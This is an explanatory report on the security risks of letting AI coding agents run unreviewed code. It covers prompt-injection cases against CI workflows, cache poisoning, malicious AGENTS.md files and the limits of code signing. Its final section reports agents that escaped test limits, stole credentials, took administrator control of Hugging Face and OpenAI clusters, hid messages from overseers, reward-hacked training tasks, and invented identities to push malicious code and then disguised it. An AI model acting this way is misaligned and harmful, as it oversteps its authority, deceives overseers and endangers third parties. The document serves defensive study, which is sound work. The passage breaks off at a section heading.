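# Running code written by language models: the security risks, and the case for signing code changes and training data

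## How model output becomes running code, and what signatures prove

A language model is a program that predicts text, including computer code. Once someone connects a model to a command line, the text it produces can run as commands that delete files, install software or start other programs. A language model that works in a loop and can use tools, such as a command line, to act on a computer is usually called an agent. Programmers use agents to write, test and repair software, often with little supervision.

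The security problem is largely that an agent can run code within seconds of writing it, before any person has read it. Code is unreviewed if it runs or is added to a project before anyone other than its author has checked it. Such code can do harm through whatever the machine can reach, including passwords and access keys, the servers that publish software, the training of new models, and expensive computing hardware. Most of the defences are older than language models. Security engineers have long confined programs they distrust, reviewed changes, and signed files so that later users can tell where the files came from.

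### One request through an agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the loop behind Codex CLI, an OpenAI agent that runs on the programmer's own machine. In its example, a programmer asks the agent to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the introductory text file that most software projects carry.

1. An ordinary program around the model, known as the harness, assembles a prompt. It contains general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the programmer's request.
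2. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which generates either a final answer or a tool call, meaning a structured request for an action. Here the first tool call is a command to print the README.
3. The harness executes the command.
4. The harness appends the command's output, in this case the text of the README, to the prompt and queries the model again.
5. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call.

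Bolin notes that one request can set off hundreds of tool calls. The model only produces text. The harness runs the tool calls written in that text, including any that read or write the disk, so a control in the harness or the operating system can stop a command that the model has already written.

The command normally runs with the programmer's own permissions, so it can read whatever the programmer can read, including saved access keys. *Claude Code Sandbox*, a working note from the software firm makandra, describes this default for Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, Claude Code starts out read-only and needs approval for most commands. But people tire of approving commands, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of prompts. Most of those commands were probably harmless,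 so the figure does not show that 93% of prompts went unread. But because users approve nearly every prompt, an approval is poor evidence that anyone looked at the command.

### Why this differs from running a checked program

Someone can examine and test a conventional compiled program, then install the same file on a thousand machines. The results remain valid as long as the file stays the same. An agent's command has no such record of testing, because the agent has only just written it. The command may never run again, and a different README might have led to a different one.

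Outsiders can exploit that last dependence because step 4 puts the README's text into the same prompt as the programmer's request. If a stranger has edited the README to include a sentence addressed to the model, the model may act on it. This is called prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will read it, written so that the model takes it as an instruction.

Security engineers solved a similar-looking problem in databases, where attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. The fix was to mark the form's contents as data, so that the database engine cannot interpret them as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent fix, because a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text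 so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Codex labels the parts of its prompt by priority, and developers train models to put real instructions above anything in the data that resembles one. David C counts such training among attempts to overlay a distinction on a technology that lacks it. These attempts lower the odds of a successful attack, but he thinks it very possible that nothing will ever bring the odds to zero. He advises designers to assume that an attacker could use any tool the model can call.

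NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes a test of a filter that inspects code after the model writes it and before the harness runs it. The company's AI red team, staff who attack systems to find their weaknesses, examined PandasAI, a library that turns plain-language questions about data into Python code and executes it. The library filtered out dangerous operations, but the team got past the filter by calling functions in unapproved libraries that the approved libraries had loaded. NVIDIA reported the problem in June 2024 and the maintainers released fixes in July; in November NVIDIA sent them a new demonstration that used routes still open. One library doesn't prove that every filter fails, but the difficulty is general, because an attacker needs only one route through the programming language that the filter's designer didn't foresee. NVIDIA concludes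 that developers should treat model-written code as untrusted, even if it passes a filter, and isolate it when it runs.

### The pipeline

Code that an agent writes on one machine often travels much further. A pipeline is the automated chain that takes code or data from its source to a released program or a trained model. Two such chains matter here:

**Software:** source → pull request → merge → build → release

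**Models:** data collection → training → model release

A pull request is a proposed code change that others can read before it is merged, or added to the project. Continuous integration and delivery (CI/CD) servers then test, build and publish the code automatically. The build usually also downloads dependencies, the outside software a program needs.

| Stage | What happens | How unreviewed code or data can enter |
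|---|---|---|
| Source | People and agents write code and try it out | An agent runs commands as it writes them; an account with direct write access skips the pull request |
| Pull request | Others read the change while servers test it | The automatic test runs the proposed code before anyone has approved it |
| Merge | The change joins the project | A reviewer approves without reading, or the author alters the change after approval |
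| Build | Servers turn source into a package | A dependency brings in outside code; another job leaves altered files in a shared cache |
| Release | A public registry distributes the package | Someone with a stolen publishing credential uploads a package of their own |
| Data collection | Developers gather training examples | Outsiders write pages or files that the developers later collect |
| Training | A computing cluster runs training code on the data | The job uses code or data other than what reviewers saw |
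| Model release | Users download the finished model | Someone substitutes other files on the way to the user |

For the software chain, SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* gives a much longer catalogue. SLSA is an industry framework for judging how well a software producer protects this chain. In one of the catalogue's examples, a robot account may submit automatically generated files without review, so anyone who takes over the account can skip review too. An agent with permission to merge its own changes would create the same risk. The catalogue also notes that every dependency has its own chain with the same weak points, and so do that dependency's dependencies. It states that SLSA currently has no remedy for a reviewer who approves changes without reading them, or for a harmful change that looks harmless.

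The two chains connect in two places. Training code is software, so a bad merge can reach a training run. A released model may also be used in a later agent that writes new pull requests.

### Three sources of harmful code

The most obvious source of insecure code is model error. *LLMs Writing Code?* (Rempe, 2025), written for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists insecure functions, outdated libraries and database queries built from unchecked input. The model introduces these flaws by reproducing faulty patterns, without anyone intending harm.

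An outside attacker can also steer the model, either through prompt injection while the agent works or through data poisoning before that. In data poisoning, the attacker places examples in the training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants.

The third source is the system itself, which may pursue something outside its authorised scope with no outsider involved. Anthropic's engineers divide dangerous agent actions differently, into honest mistakes, prompt injection, overeagerness and misaligned models, which follow goals of their own. Overeagerness is harder to classify, because an agent that is denied access, finds a credential and uses it may still be working on the user's task, and its code may contain no error. But the user never authorised that step, so it belongs to the third source. A misbehaving system is any AI system that acts outside its authorised scope,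 whatever the cause.

The distinction matters when choosing a defence. Screening incoming text for injected instructions doesn't prevent a model's own mistakes. Ordinary tests check that a program does its job, so they can pass code that also leaks a key. The three can look alike after the damage, since any of them can delete a database. Limits on what the code can access work regardless of the source. Rempe lists excessive privileges as a separate risk because broad access can turn one bad line into a breach of the whole system.

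### Digests, signatures and logs

A person who receives a finished file may want to know where it came from. Limits on running code do not help with this, but cryptography offers partial answers. A very small file is enough to show how.

A hash function is a fixed calculation that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, called a digest. For a file containing only the word "hello", the widely used hash function SHA-256 produces a 64-character digest beginning 2cf24dba. If the file instead reads "Hello", the digest begins 185f8db3 and has no visible relation to the first. There are more possible files than digests, so some files must share a digest, but nobody has found two that do under SHA-256.

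A digest posted beside a file on a website protects against accidents. It does little against an attacker who controls the website and can replace both. Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, state the limit exactly: a checksum, which is a digest used in this way, verifies content but not origin. A digital signature adds the origin. The signer holds two mathematically linked keys, one private and one public. Write *H* for the hash function, *m* for the file and *s* for the signature:

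- The signer computes *d* = *H*(*m*), then *s* = Sign(private key, *d*), and publishes *m* and *s*.
- The recipient, who has received some file *m′*, computes *H*(*m′*) and runs Verify(public key, *H*(*m′*), *s*).

If *m′* is still "hello", the two digests match and verification succeeds. If an attacker has changed it to "Hello" in transit, the recipient computes 185f8db3… but the signature fits only 2cf24dba…, so verification fails. The attacker can easily compute the new digest, but cannot make a matching signature without the private key. Correcting a spelling mistake breaks the signature just as inserting malicious code does, so a failed verification doesn't show what kind of change was made.

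The verifier also needs to know whose key made the signature, because an attacker could sign the altered file with a new key and present that key as the programmer's. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, addresses this with certificates. The signer first proves an identity, such as an email address or a particular automated job on a build server. A certificate authority checks the proof and issues a short-lived certificate that ties the identity to a new public key. The signing software discards the private key after one use, so nobody has to guard it for years.

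Sigstore then records the digest, signature and certificate in a transparency log, a public append-only list in which outsiders can detect later removal or alteration. *An Introduction to Rekor*, by the security vendor Chainguard, compares this log to a bulletin board where anyone can post and nobody can take a post down. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, any third party can check the log cryptographically. Purdue University runs a monitor to confirm that the log only grows, according to Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions*. The log does not prevent misuse of an identity, but an owner who checks it can discover a signature she never made.

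A signature on the file alone does not show how the file was made. Provenance is the record of where an artefact came from, who or what made it, and from which inputs. An attestation is a signed statement about an artefact, and it often includes its provenance. The attestations described in GitHub's *Artifact attestations* identify the repository (the project's store of code), the exact version of the source, the automated job that built the artefact and the event that triggered the job. For the small file, an attestation might link digest 2cf24dba… to one version of one project and one build job. GitHub, which hosts code and runs such builds, warns that attestations bring no security benefit until somebody verifies them, and that even a verified attestation does not guarantee that the artefact is secure.

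### Unchanged, vouched for, safe

Signatures help establish whether a file's bytes are unchanged and who vouched for them, but not whether the file is safe, although these three questions are easy to confuse.

A package can have a valid attestation and still be malicious. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package files across 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and all of the files had valid attestations. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) reconstructs the attack. An outsider submitted a pull request, and a badly configured automatic check ran its code with the same trust as the project's own code. That code left altered files in a shared cache. When TanStack's real release job later loaded those files, the attackers' code took the job's identity token from memory and used it to publish the malicious packages. The attack spread to more than 170 packages,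 including some from other organisations.

Someone who verified one of those malicious packages would have found that its bytes had not changed since signing and that its attestation correctly named TanStack's repository, release job and main branch. According to SLSA, a rule that accepted only packages from the expected build server would have let the package through, but a platform with stricter isolation between builds would have blocked this route. The clue, which was not in the signatures, was that both release jobs had failed, yet new packages had appeared while they ran.

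The case also shows how narrow the answer to the second question can be, because a signature proves only that somebody used a credential. Concluding that the rightful holder used it requires a further inference, which agents make less reliable even when nobody has stolen the credential. Git, the standard tool for tracking code changes, allows an agent working in a programmer's account to sign its changes with the programmer's key. Every check will then attribute the changes to a person who may never have read them. Similarly, a signature on a training dataset can identify the publisher of a million examples without showing that anybody has looked through them.

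## Finding where outsiders can get code run

Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue, a public report of a bug or a request, in most public projects. If the project has an agent that sorts new issues, that stranger can put text into the agent's prompt. How much harm the text can do depends on what the project lets the agent do. Someone securing the pipeline can list its agents and ask the same questions about each:

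- What does it read that outsiders can write? Issue titles, pull request descriptions and comments are the obvious answers, but proposed code, web pages and files from dependencies count too.
- What can it execute? A full command line is the widest answer. Editing an issue or approving a change is also an action.
- Which credentials can it reach? These include keys that the project passes to the agent, keys that other software leaves on the same machine, and the keys of any later job that uses files the agent's job can write.

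The danger comes from combining text written by strangers with the power to act on it. An agent that reads strangers' issues and can only attach labels will at worst attach wrong ones, unless another job acts on the labels. If the same agent has a command line and a route to a publishing key, a stranger may be able to get malicious code to everyone who installs the software. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for a similar combination of untrusted content, private data and a way to communicate externally. Willison's term is about leaks, while checking what the agent can execute also catches attacks that steal nothing, such as persuading a reviewing agent to approve a bad change.

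### The Cline case

Cline is an open-source coding agent with millions of users. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow, an automated job on GitHub's servers, in which Anthropic's Claude read and responded to each new issue. On 9 February 2026, Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan) disclosed in *Clinejection* that this workflow put Cline's releases at risk.

Any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and the issue's title went straight into the prompt. The agent could run shell commands, write files and fetch web pages. Its credentials looked more limited. *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account (Rizwan, 2026), reports that the workflow could read the repository and write to issues but could not push code.

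The cache gave an attacker a way around that restriction. GitHub lets jobs save files, such as downloaded dependencies, for later jobs to reuse, and all jobs on a project's main branch share one cache. An attacker with code running in the triage job could push out the legitimate entries and replace them with altered files. Cline's nightly release job loaded its dependencies from that cache. The job also held the keys for publishing to npm (the main registry for JavaScript packages) and to two marketplaces for editor extensions.

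Those keys were meant for the nightly test version, but anyone who stole them could also publish the production version. The marketplaces tie each key to a publisher rather than to a single extension, and Cline used one npm package for both test and production releases.

The evidence for each link in this chain differs:

- Khan reproduced the first link, from issue title to running code, in a copy of the repository with his own API key. Claude ran his code in every attempt.
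- He worked out the cache link from Cline's workflow files and GitHub's rules. He had used the technique in earlier disclosures, but he does not report running it against Cline.
- Somebody apparently did tamper with the cache. Between 31 January and 3 February, nightly jobs failed in a way that matches a tool Khan had published. He could not tell who was responsible or how they got in.
- On 10 February an anonymous sender told Khan they held working npm and OpenVSX keys for Cline.
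- On 17 February someone used a compromised npm key to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program without authorisation. Cline confirms this.

Nobody has shown publicly that whoever published the release got in through an issue title. Khan presumes that they exploited the same flaw. Rizwan presents the flaw as the cause, but says of the release itself only that a third party used a key that was still active. The tampering and the email make a connection likely, but the demonstration doesn't establish that the flaw was used to publish the real release.

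The release did little damage, though the attacker could have used the same key to publish something much worse. Its only substantive change was an installation script that added OpenClaw, an unrelated and legitimate open-source project. The Cline program itself was unchanged. The release stayed current for about eight hours, during which the security vendor StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

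Khan had reported the flaw privately on 1 January and followed up three times. Cline removed the workflow 39 days after that first report, within half an hour of his public post. But its staff then deleted the wrong npm key. They could have caught the mistake by testing the exposed key. Instead they checked a management page, which showed no active keys because it did not list that one. On 11 February Cline told Khan that it had revoked everything.

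Several simple changes would have broken the chain earlier. Khan recommends that the triage agent have no shell, that jobs with publishing keys load nothing from a cache, and that nightly versions use a separate publishing identity. Cline has since removed the triage agent and the caches, and it now publishes to npm with provenance and no long-lived keys. Its production release workflow already required a maintainer's approval, but someone with a publishing key can upload a package without using the workflow.

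### The same pattern elsewhere

Cline's maintainers added their triage agent 17 days after the security vendor Aikido published a warning about this design. The warning, Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, described workflows that place strangers' text in a prompt and give the model both tools and valuable keys. Daelman's main case was Google's repository for Gemini CLI, the company's command-line coding agent. The triage agent there could print text and view, edit or comment on issues, but it had no general shell. Even so, hidden instructions in Daelman's test made the agent copy its keys into the text of the issue, which anyone can read in a public project.

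Google's workflow kept the issue text in separate variables, a precaution against an older attack in which text from a form is run as part of a shell command. The model still read the text, so the precaution did not prevent prompt injection. Daelman tested on a private copy with dummy credentials, and Google fixed the workflow within four days of his report. He claims that at least five Fortune 500 companies had the same problem, but he names none of them, and Aikido sells a scanner for it.

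By default, only users with write access can start the workflows that Anthropic and OpenAI supply for GitHub. Each has a setting that lets anyone start the agent, and Cline had turned it on. Isbarov and colleagues found roughly 30,300 workflow files that mention Anthropic's version in September 2026. This count indicates how widely projects use that version but doesn't measure how many have removed the restriction.

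The vendors' own repositories were vulnerable too. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) summarises research that Novee presented at the Black Hat security conference in August. In Anthropic's repository, instructions injected through a GitHub issue led Claude Code to run code and reveal GitHub and Anthropic credentials. Anthropic released several patches for the flaw, which is listed as CVE-2026-54316. The researchers also bypassed Google's limits on which shell commands its agent could run. Google gave that flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and changed which files and settings its agent trusts when it runs unattended.

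An inventory should cover the harness as well as the model. BeyondTrust's *How Command Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Leads to GitHub Token Compromise* describes an older kind of attack, in which input ends up inside a shell command. A model that refuses every injected instruction would not stop this attack. BeyondTrust reported the flaw on 16 December 2025, and OpenAI issued a first fix a week later and more in January.

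### Tests on live workflows

Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to compare which entry points matter most, since single cases show only that an attack is possible. The software creates a temporary GitHub repository, installs a real workflow built around an agent, submits a malicious pull request or issue, and checks what the agent did. It detects thefts by inspecting the repository directly. The researchers used a second model to decide whether a reviewing agent had missed a planted flaw, and checked that model's answers by hand. They tried eleven attacks on five workflows, which used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and ran each attack five times.

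Where the instructions appeared made a large difference. When they were in the text of a pull request or issue, six of nine models refused every attack in the main comparison. When they were in a configuration file, seven of the nine obeyed both attacks, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the test. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted.

Projects keep standing instructions for agents in files with names such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md, and the harness loads these before the agent starts work. The job fetches the proposed change before this happens, so if an outsider's pull request contains such a file, the harness loads it as though the project's owners had written it. An attack that uses such a file can work without a shell or a credential. In one test, the pull request added a security check with a subtle flaw, along with an instruction file that described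 such checks as another team's responsibility. Claude mentioned the flaw only when the file was absent.

In GitInject, all three Claude models refused injections placed in pull request and issue text, yet Claude Opus 4.5 obeyed Khan's issue title every time. This may be because Khan's title was an instruction to install a package, which looks like routine work, while the failed GitInject attacks were mostly attempts to get secrets or a lenient review. Neither study tested this explanation. A model's refusal of blatant requests is weak evidence that it will refuse plausible ones.

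Isbarov and colleagues also compared their live results with three established simulators, which imitate an agent's tools instead of running them. Of 69 combinations of attack, model and task, 14 succeeded on GitHub. AgentDojo missed 10 of those, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all 14. One reason is that GitHub's standard step for fetching code saves the repository token to a file, which the simulated machines don't have. Testing from the wrong account can cause the opposite mistake. One attack worked five times from the repository owner's account, but the workflow never started from an outsider's account. Someone filling in the credentials column should therefore check the real machine as well as the workflow file, and test from an account with no privileges.

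The researchers then measured several defences against the nine attacks that use pull requests, and against five ordinary review tasks.

| Change to the workflow | Attacks that still succeed (of 9) | Ordinary tasks that still succeed (of 5) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Do not save the repository token to disk | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools, including the shell | 5 | 4 |
| Delete Markdown files (.md) before the agent starts | 3 | 4 |
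| All three of these | 2 | 4 |
| All three, and ignore authors outside a trusted list | 0 | 3 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 | 4 |

The first change has no drawbacks, so there is little reason not to make it. Every attack came from an author outside the trusted list, so the zero in the table is less impressive than it looks. In the last row, the agent can no longer merge a bad change by itself, but the attacks still corrupt its review, so a person who relies on that review may merge the change anyway.

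For the experiment, the researchers altered Google's workflow to let outsiders' pull requests reach its secrets, so the theft of the Gemini key works only in projects with that riskier setting. Five successes in five runs are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%. The study leaves out projects in which a maintainer approves each run, because withholding approval stops all of these attacks.

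### Instructions in trusted files

Configuration files are also a risk on a programmer's own machine. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) describes tests in which researchers gave the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot a file of coding rules containing hidden malicious instructions, set an ordinary programming task and recorded the commands that ran. Both tools carried out the hidden instructions, and Isbarov and colleagues report that success rates reached 84%. The rule files came from a public collection, and programmers copy such files to avoid writing their own.

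A dependency can also write the AGENTS.md file. In *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, NVIDIA's red team built a malicious library, included it in a small program and told OpenAI's Codex to change the program's greeting. When the library detected that it was running inside Codex, it wrote a new AGENTS.md. Codex followed the file and added a five-minute pause to the program, which it left out of its description of the change. It also added a comment asking other models not to mention the pause, and the automatic summary of the pull request omitted it.

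NVIDIA reported this on 1 July 2025. OpenAI asked what the attack added beyond an ordinary compromised dependency, and whether the pause would be visible in the diff, the line-by-line list of changes a reviewer can read. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly increase the risk, and it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment.

OpenAI is right that the attacker already has code running, and the malicious library could have edited the program directly. But the agent also gives the attacker a way to get the change out of the isolated environment. In NVIDIA's test the agent had no internet access, and the change left in a pull request whose description matched the programmer's request. If someone merges the change, it stays in the project even after the library is gone. A person who reads the diff will still see the pause, so the added risk depends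 mostly on whether anybody reads it.

The reply also doesn't cover the GitInject attacks, which need no compromised dependency because the outsider puts the instruction file in an unmerged pull request. The Novee researchers found another variant in OpenAI's own repository, where an altered AGENTS.md could carry an attacker's instructions from one stage of a workflow to the next. According to Underhill, OpenAI then separated the stages and documented the file as untrusted input. In doing so, OpenAI accepted that an attacker may control the file, but did not withdraw its reply to NVIDIA, which concerned a different route.

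Agents that do security work belong in the inventory too. They need broad access to find or repair flaws, and the code they examine may be hostile. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* warns that attackers can use an agent with this access to compromise the machine it runs on.

### How often outsiders try

Nakibly and Babo (2026) provide the best available count in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* They searched about 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to agents. After reviewing the candidates by hand, they found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. Automatic screening alone would have greatly overcounted the attacks, since manual review confirmed only 32 of the 1,019 items that their models had labelled as attacks.

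An average rate understates the risk to a prominent project, because the attackers chose their targets. Of the 43 attacks, 19 were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. More than half addressed an agent that the project ran, most often one for triage. Nine named the agent's tools or output fields, so the attacker must have read the workflow first. Attackers most often aimed to steal credentials. One account posted eleven of the attacks, all in its own repositories, as bait for other people's agents.

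The researchers also replayed the attacks against five current models with imitation tools. Four models never followed the attacker's instructions. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, was the smallest and fastest, and it followed them in eight of the 43 attacks. Seven of those eight targeted triage agents, which run on every new issue, so a small, fast model is a natural choice for them. Each model gave only one response per attack, and a real project's prompts and harness could make the results better or worse.

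The count is a lower bound because it leaves out instructions in plain view, such as the issue title used in Khan's attack. Of the 43 attacks counted, 34 were still online and intact on 10 November 2026. Closing an issue doesn't remove its text, so an agent that searches past issues can still read it.

Removing hidden comments before the agent reads them stopped every successful attack in the replay, but it would also break some legitimate uses. Two thirds of the 2,281 hidden messages to AI systems came from projects coordinating their own agents, for example to mark which agent had claimed a task. Nakibly and Babo found 47 such markers that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment can type the same marker, although the researchers did not test whether the projects check who wrote it, and they saw no attacker copy a real one. They recommend removing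 outsiders' hidden text, keeping the project's own, and accepting an approval only from an account with the right to give it.

### A worked inventory

Suppose a small open-source project publishes a library for cleaning data. It runs an agent on every new issue and pull request to answer questions, review changes and run the tests. Its inventory of places where outsiders can get code run might include a shell and a shared cache. These deserve attention first, because together they recreate the route that Khan described at Cline.

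| What to check | What the project finds | What an outsider could do | First change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start the agent | Anyone with a GitHub account | Run it at will and increase the project's bill | Require a maintainer to start it for unknown authors |
| Text it reads | Titles, descriptions and comments, including hidden ones | Steer its answers and reviews | Remove outsiders' hidden text; treat the rest as hostile |
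| Instruction files | It loads AGENTS.md from the pull request | Tell the reviewer what to ignore | Load instruction files only from the main branch |
| Dependencies | The tests install whatever the pull request lists | Run code without persuading the model | Run the tests in a separate job with no keys |
| What it can execute | Any shell command | Turn one accepted instruction into running code | Allow only reading files and posting comments |
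| Keys the project passes to it | A model API key and a token that can change code | Spend money or alter the project | Use a token that can only comment; cap spending |
| Keys left on the machine | The repository token, saved when the job fetched the code | Read the token from disk | Turn off saving |
| Files shared with other jobs | A cache that the release job also loads | Reach the publishing key | Build releases without the cache |
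| What happens to its output | Its "approved" label triggers an automatic merge | Get a bad change merged without using a shell | Let only a maintainer merge |

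## When an AI system itself seeks access or computing power

An agent acting on its own can use a shell, a shared cache or a readable key just as an attacker controlling it could. In 2026, agents used openings like these without instructions from any attacker. They broke into another company's production systems, proposed malicious code to a public project, and gained administrator rights over their own developer's machines.

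These cases raise the usual fears of theft and damage. Models run and train on large computing clusters, so a misbehaving system that could start jobs on one might also run more copies of itself or interfere with the training of the next model.

### The steps from running code to computing power

The argument that unreviewed code is a route to computing power has five steps, and each of them can fail.

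1. The system gets code to run in a place with access to shared services. It needs a tool that executes code, or a change that a server will execute for it, such as a pull request that starts automatic tests. It also needs a network path from there to something that other jobs use.
2. The code obtains a credential. Somebody must have left a key where the code can read it, or a flaw in some service must give one away.
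3. The credential carries authority over machines. Large clusters usually have a scheduler, which decides what program runs on which machine. Kubernetes, a widely used one, starts programs in units called pods. A key that can only list the existing pods can't start a new one.
4. The scheduler starts the job on useful hardware. Training or running a large model takes specialised chips, so enough of them must be free, and no rule may refuse the job.
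5. The job keeps running, because nobody notices it or because whoever notices takes it for legitimate work.

After obtaining a credential, a system could leave this route and alter later training instead. The credential would have to give it write access to the training code, the data or the program that scores the model's answers, and the change would have to remain in place until a training run used it.

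None of this depends on why the system acts. A stolen key gives an agent the same access whether it took the key to find a test answer or to get more computing power.

### From one dataset to several clusters

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The models named in its incident report are GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests to measure the models' full ability. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they gained it by attacking the server that supplied their software packages.

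The agents also used that server to communicate with each other, by writing messages in the names of folders they created on it. About 1,200 agents did this, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

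On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent published its own dataset on the site. Hugging Face's servers open uploaded datasets so that visitors can preview them. The agent's dataset pointed to files on the server, so the preview returned those files, including credentials for the company's production systems.

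The agents now had keys but had not yet run any code at Hugging Face. That afternoon, one of them made a server run a command hidden in a dataset's configuration. Both flaws were in the same data-loading software, according to the Hugging Face analysis quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

Around midnight, the agents had full control of one production machine and a key to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. Early on 12 July, they created pods in two connected clusters, and one pod had access to all the files on the machine it ran on. According to OpenAI, the agents went from first running code in a single worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They ran code on a total of 41 Hugging Face dataset workers.

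On 13 July the agents used a stolen key to change a private Hugging Face repository and open a draft pull request. The repository's automatic tests ran the agents' code, which sent a signal over the network. As in the TanStack attack, the code ran even though nobody merged the change. Wijk and colleagues report that the agent had given the change an inaccurate and innocuous description.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access that day. It later reconstructed about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, according to the security vendor Elastic. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models or published packages.

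The agents had completed the first three steps and begun the fourth by creating a pod, which starts a job on someone else's computers. But they used their access to collect data and more keys, and OpenAI's account of the intrusion mentions no attempt to train or run a model on Hugging Face's hardware. Not every stolen credential gave the agents further access. One GPT-5.6 agent obtained the credentials of a single worker machine, but the cluster denied its requests for wider listings and for stored secrets.

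### Inside OpenAI's own infrastructure

The argument is about a developer's own machines, so the events at OpenAI fit it more closely. On 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, agents in another test run used a recently published Linux flaw to take over a machine in OpenAI's research environment. In a separate run that day, agents found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to become administrators of the package server.

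From there, agents gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's Kubernetes clusters and created a pod with access to the underlying machine. They also obtained tokens for the services that stored secrets, managed cloud identities and ran CI/CD for the research environment. They used this access to create public network entry points, which may have exposed some internal systems to the internet.

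These agents had running code, keys and the authority to start jobs on their developer's hardware. The environment they had entered supplied the containers (isolated working areas) in which models attempt training tasks and tests. Administering those containers is not the same as controlling the chips that train a model, and OpenAI does not describe the agents using their new rights to get more computing power.

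Other agents had tried to make a later job run their code. From 9 July, in the package server's cache, they replaced a trusted container image, the package of files a container starts from, with their own version. They did this so that the altered image would load on the machine they were supposed to hack and let them complete their task. The method resembles the cache attack that Khan described at Cline, but this one took place inside an AI developer. OpenAI found no evidence that any job loaded the image.

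An alert about unusual account activity exposed the events of 19 July. Early the next day, responders stopped six pods and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. After an earlier alert, on 27 June, staff had traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. Staff can miss a real intrusion during a hacking test because they expect to see hacking.

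Agents also affected later training without changing the training code. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. OpenAI asked one agent to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. The agent found a way to write files to where the library was stored, copied the library and submitted the copy. It received a high score, so training reinforced this behaviour.

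OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that unauthorised probing of this kind had become more common as the run went on. In May, agents in training had also begun leaving each other notes on the package server. The research agents that devised the folder-name version in July had trained during that period.

There is no sign that any agent cheated in order to shape its successor, and the incentive to score well is enough to explain the cheating. But code that cheats on a training task can change the next version of the model without a stolen key or a merge, so this route to later training is shorter than the one in the argument.

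### Attacks through public projects

In late July, agents in a British government test tried to get code into a project from outside. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to find protected information. It ran seven models 122 times in total. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. The instructions did not forbid using the internet against real people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the task within the rules.

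AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, a Mythos agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the pull request, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

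The agent also sent files and messages to real people to get them or their AI coding tools to run its code, and it planted instructions for other AI systems to read. To the maintainer, this was an attack by an outsider, so the checks in a project's inventory apply unchanged.

A maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but judged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant. AISI's own monitoring detected the activity only because the agent sent data through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

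Both Sol actions came from one of its 35 runs, so the other nine runs with such actions were among Mythos 5's 43. These figures don't give a reliable rate for either model, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort. One agent had left public messages and reusable accounts on GitHub, and later agents found and used them. AISI says it plans to have METR review the case independently, and the two were still deciding the review's scope when AISI published its report.

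The testers had given AISI's agents internet access, so the agents did not need to break out of a sandbox. The Decoder reports, citing METR, that Anthropic has disclosed incidents in which agents did escape their sandboxes to cheat on tasks.

### The reported case of diverted hardware

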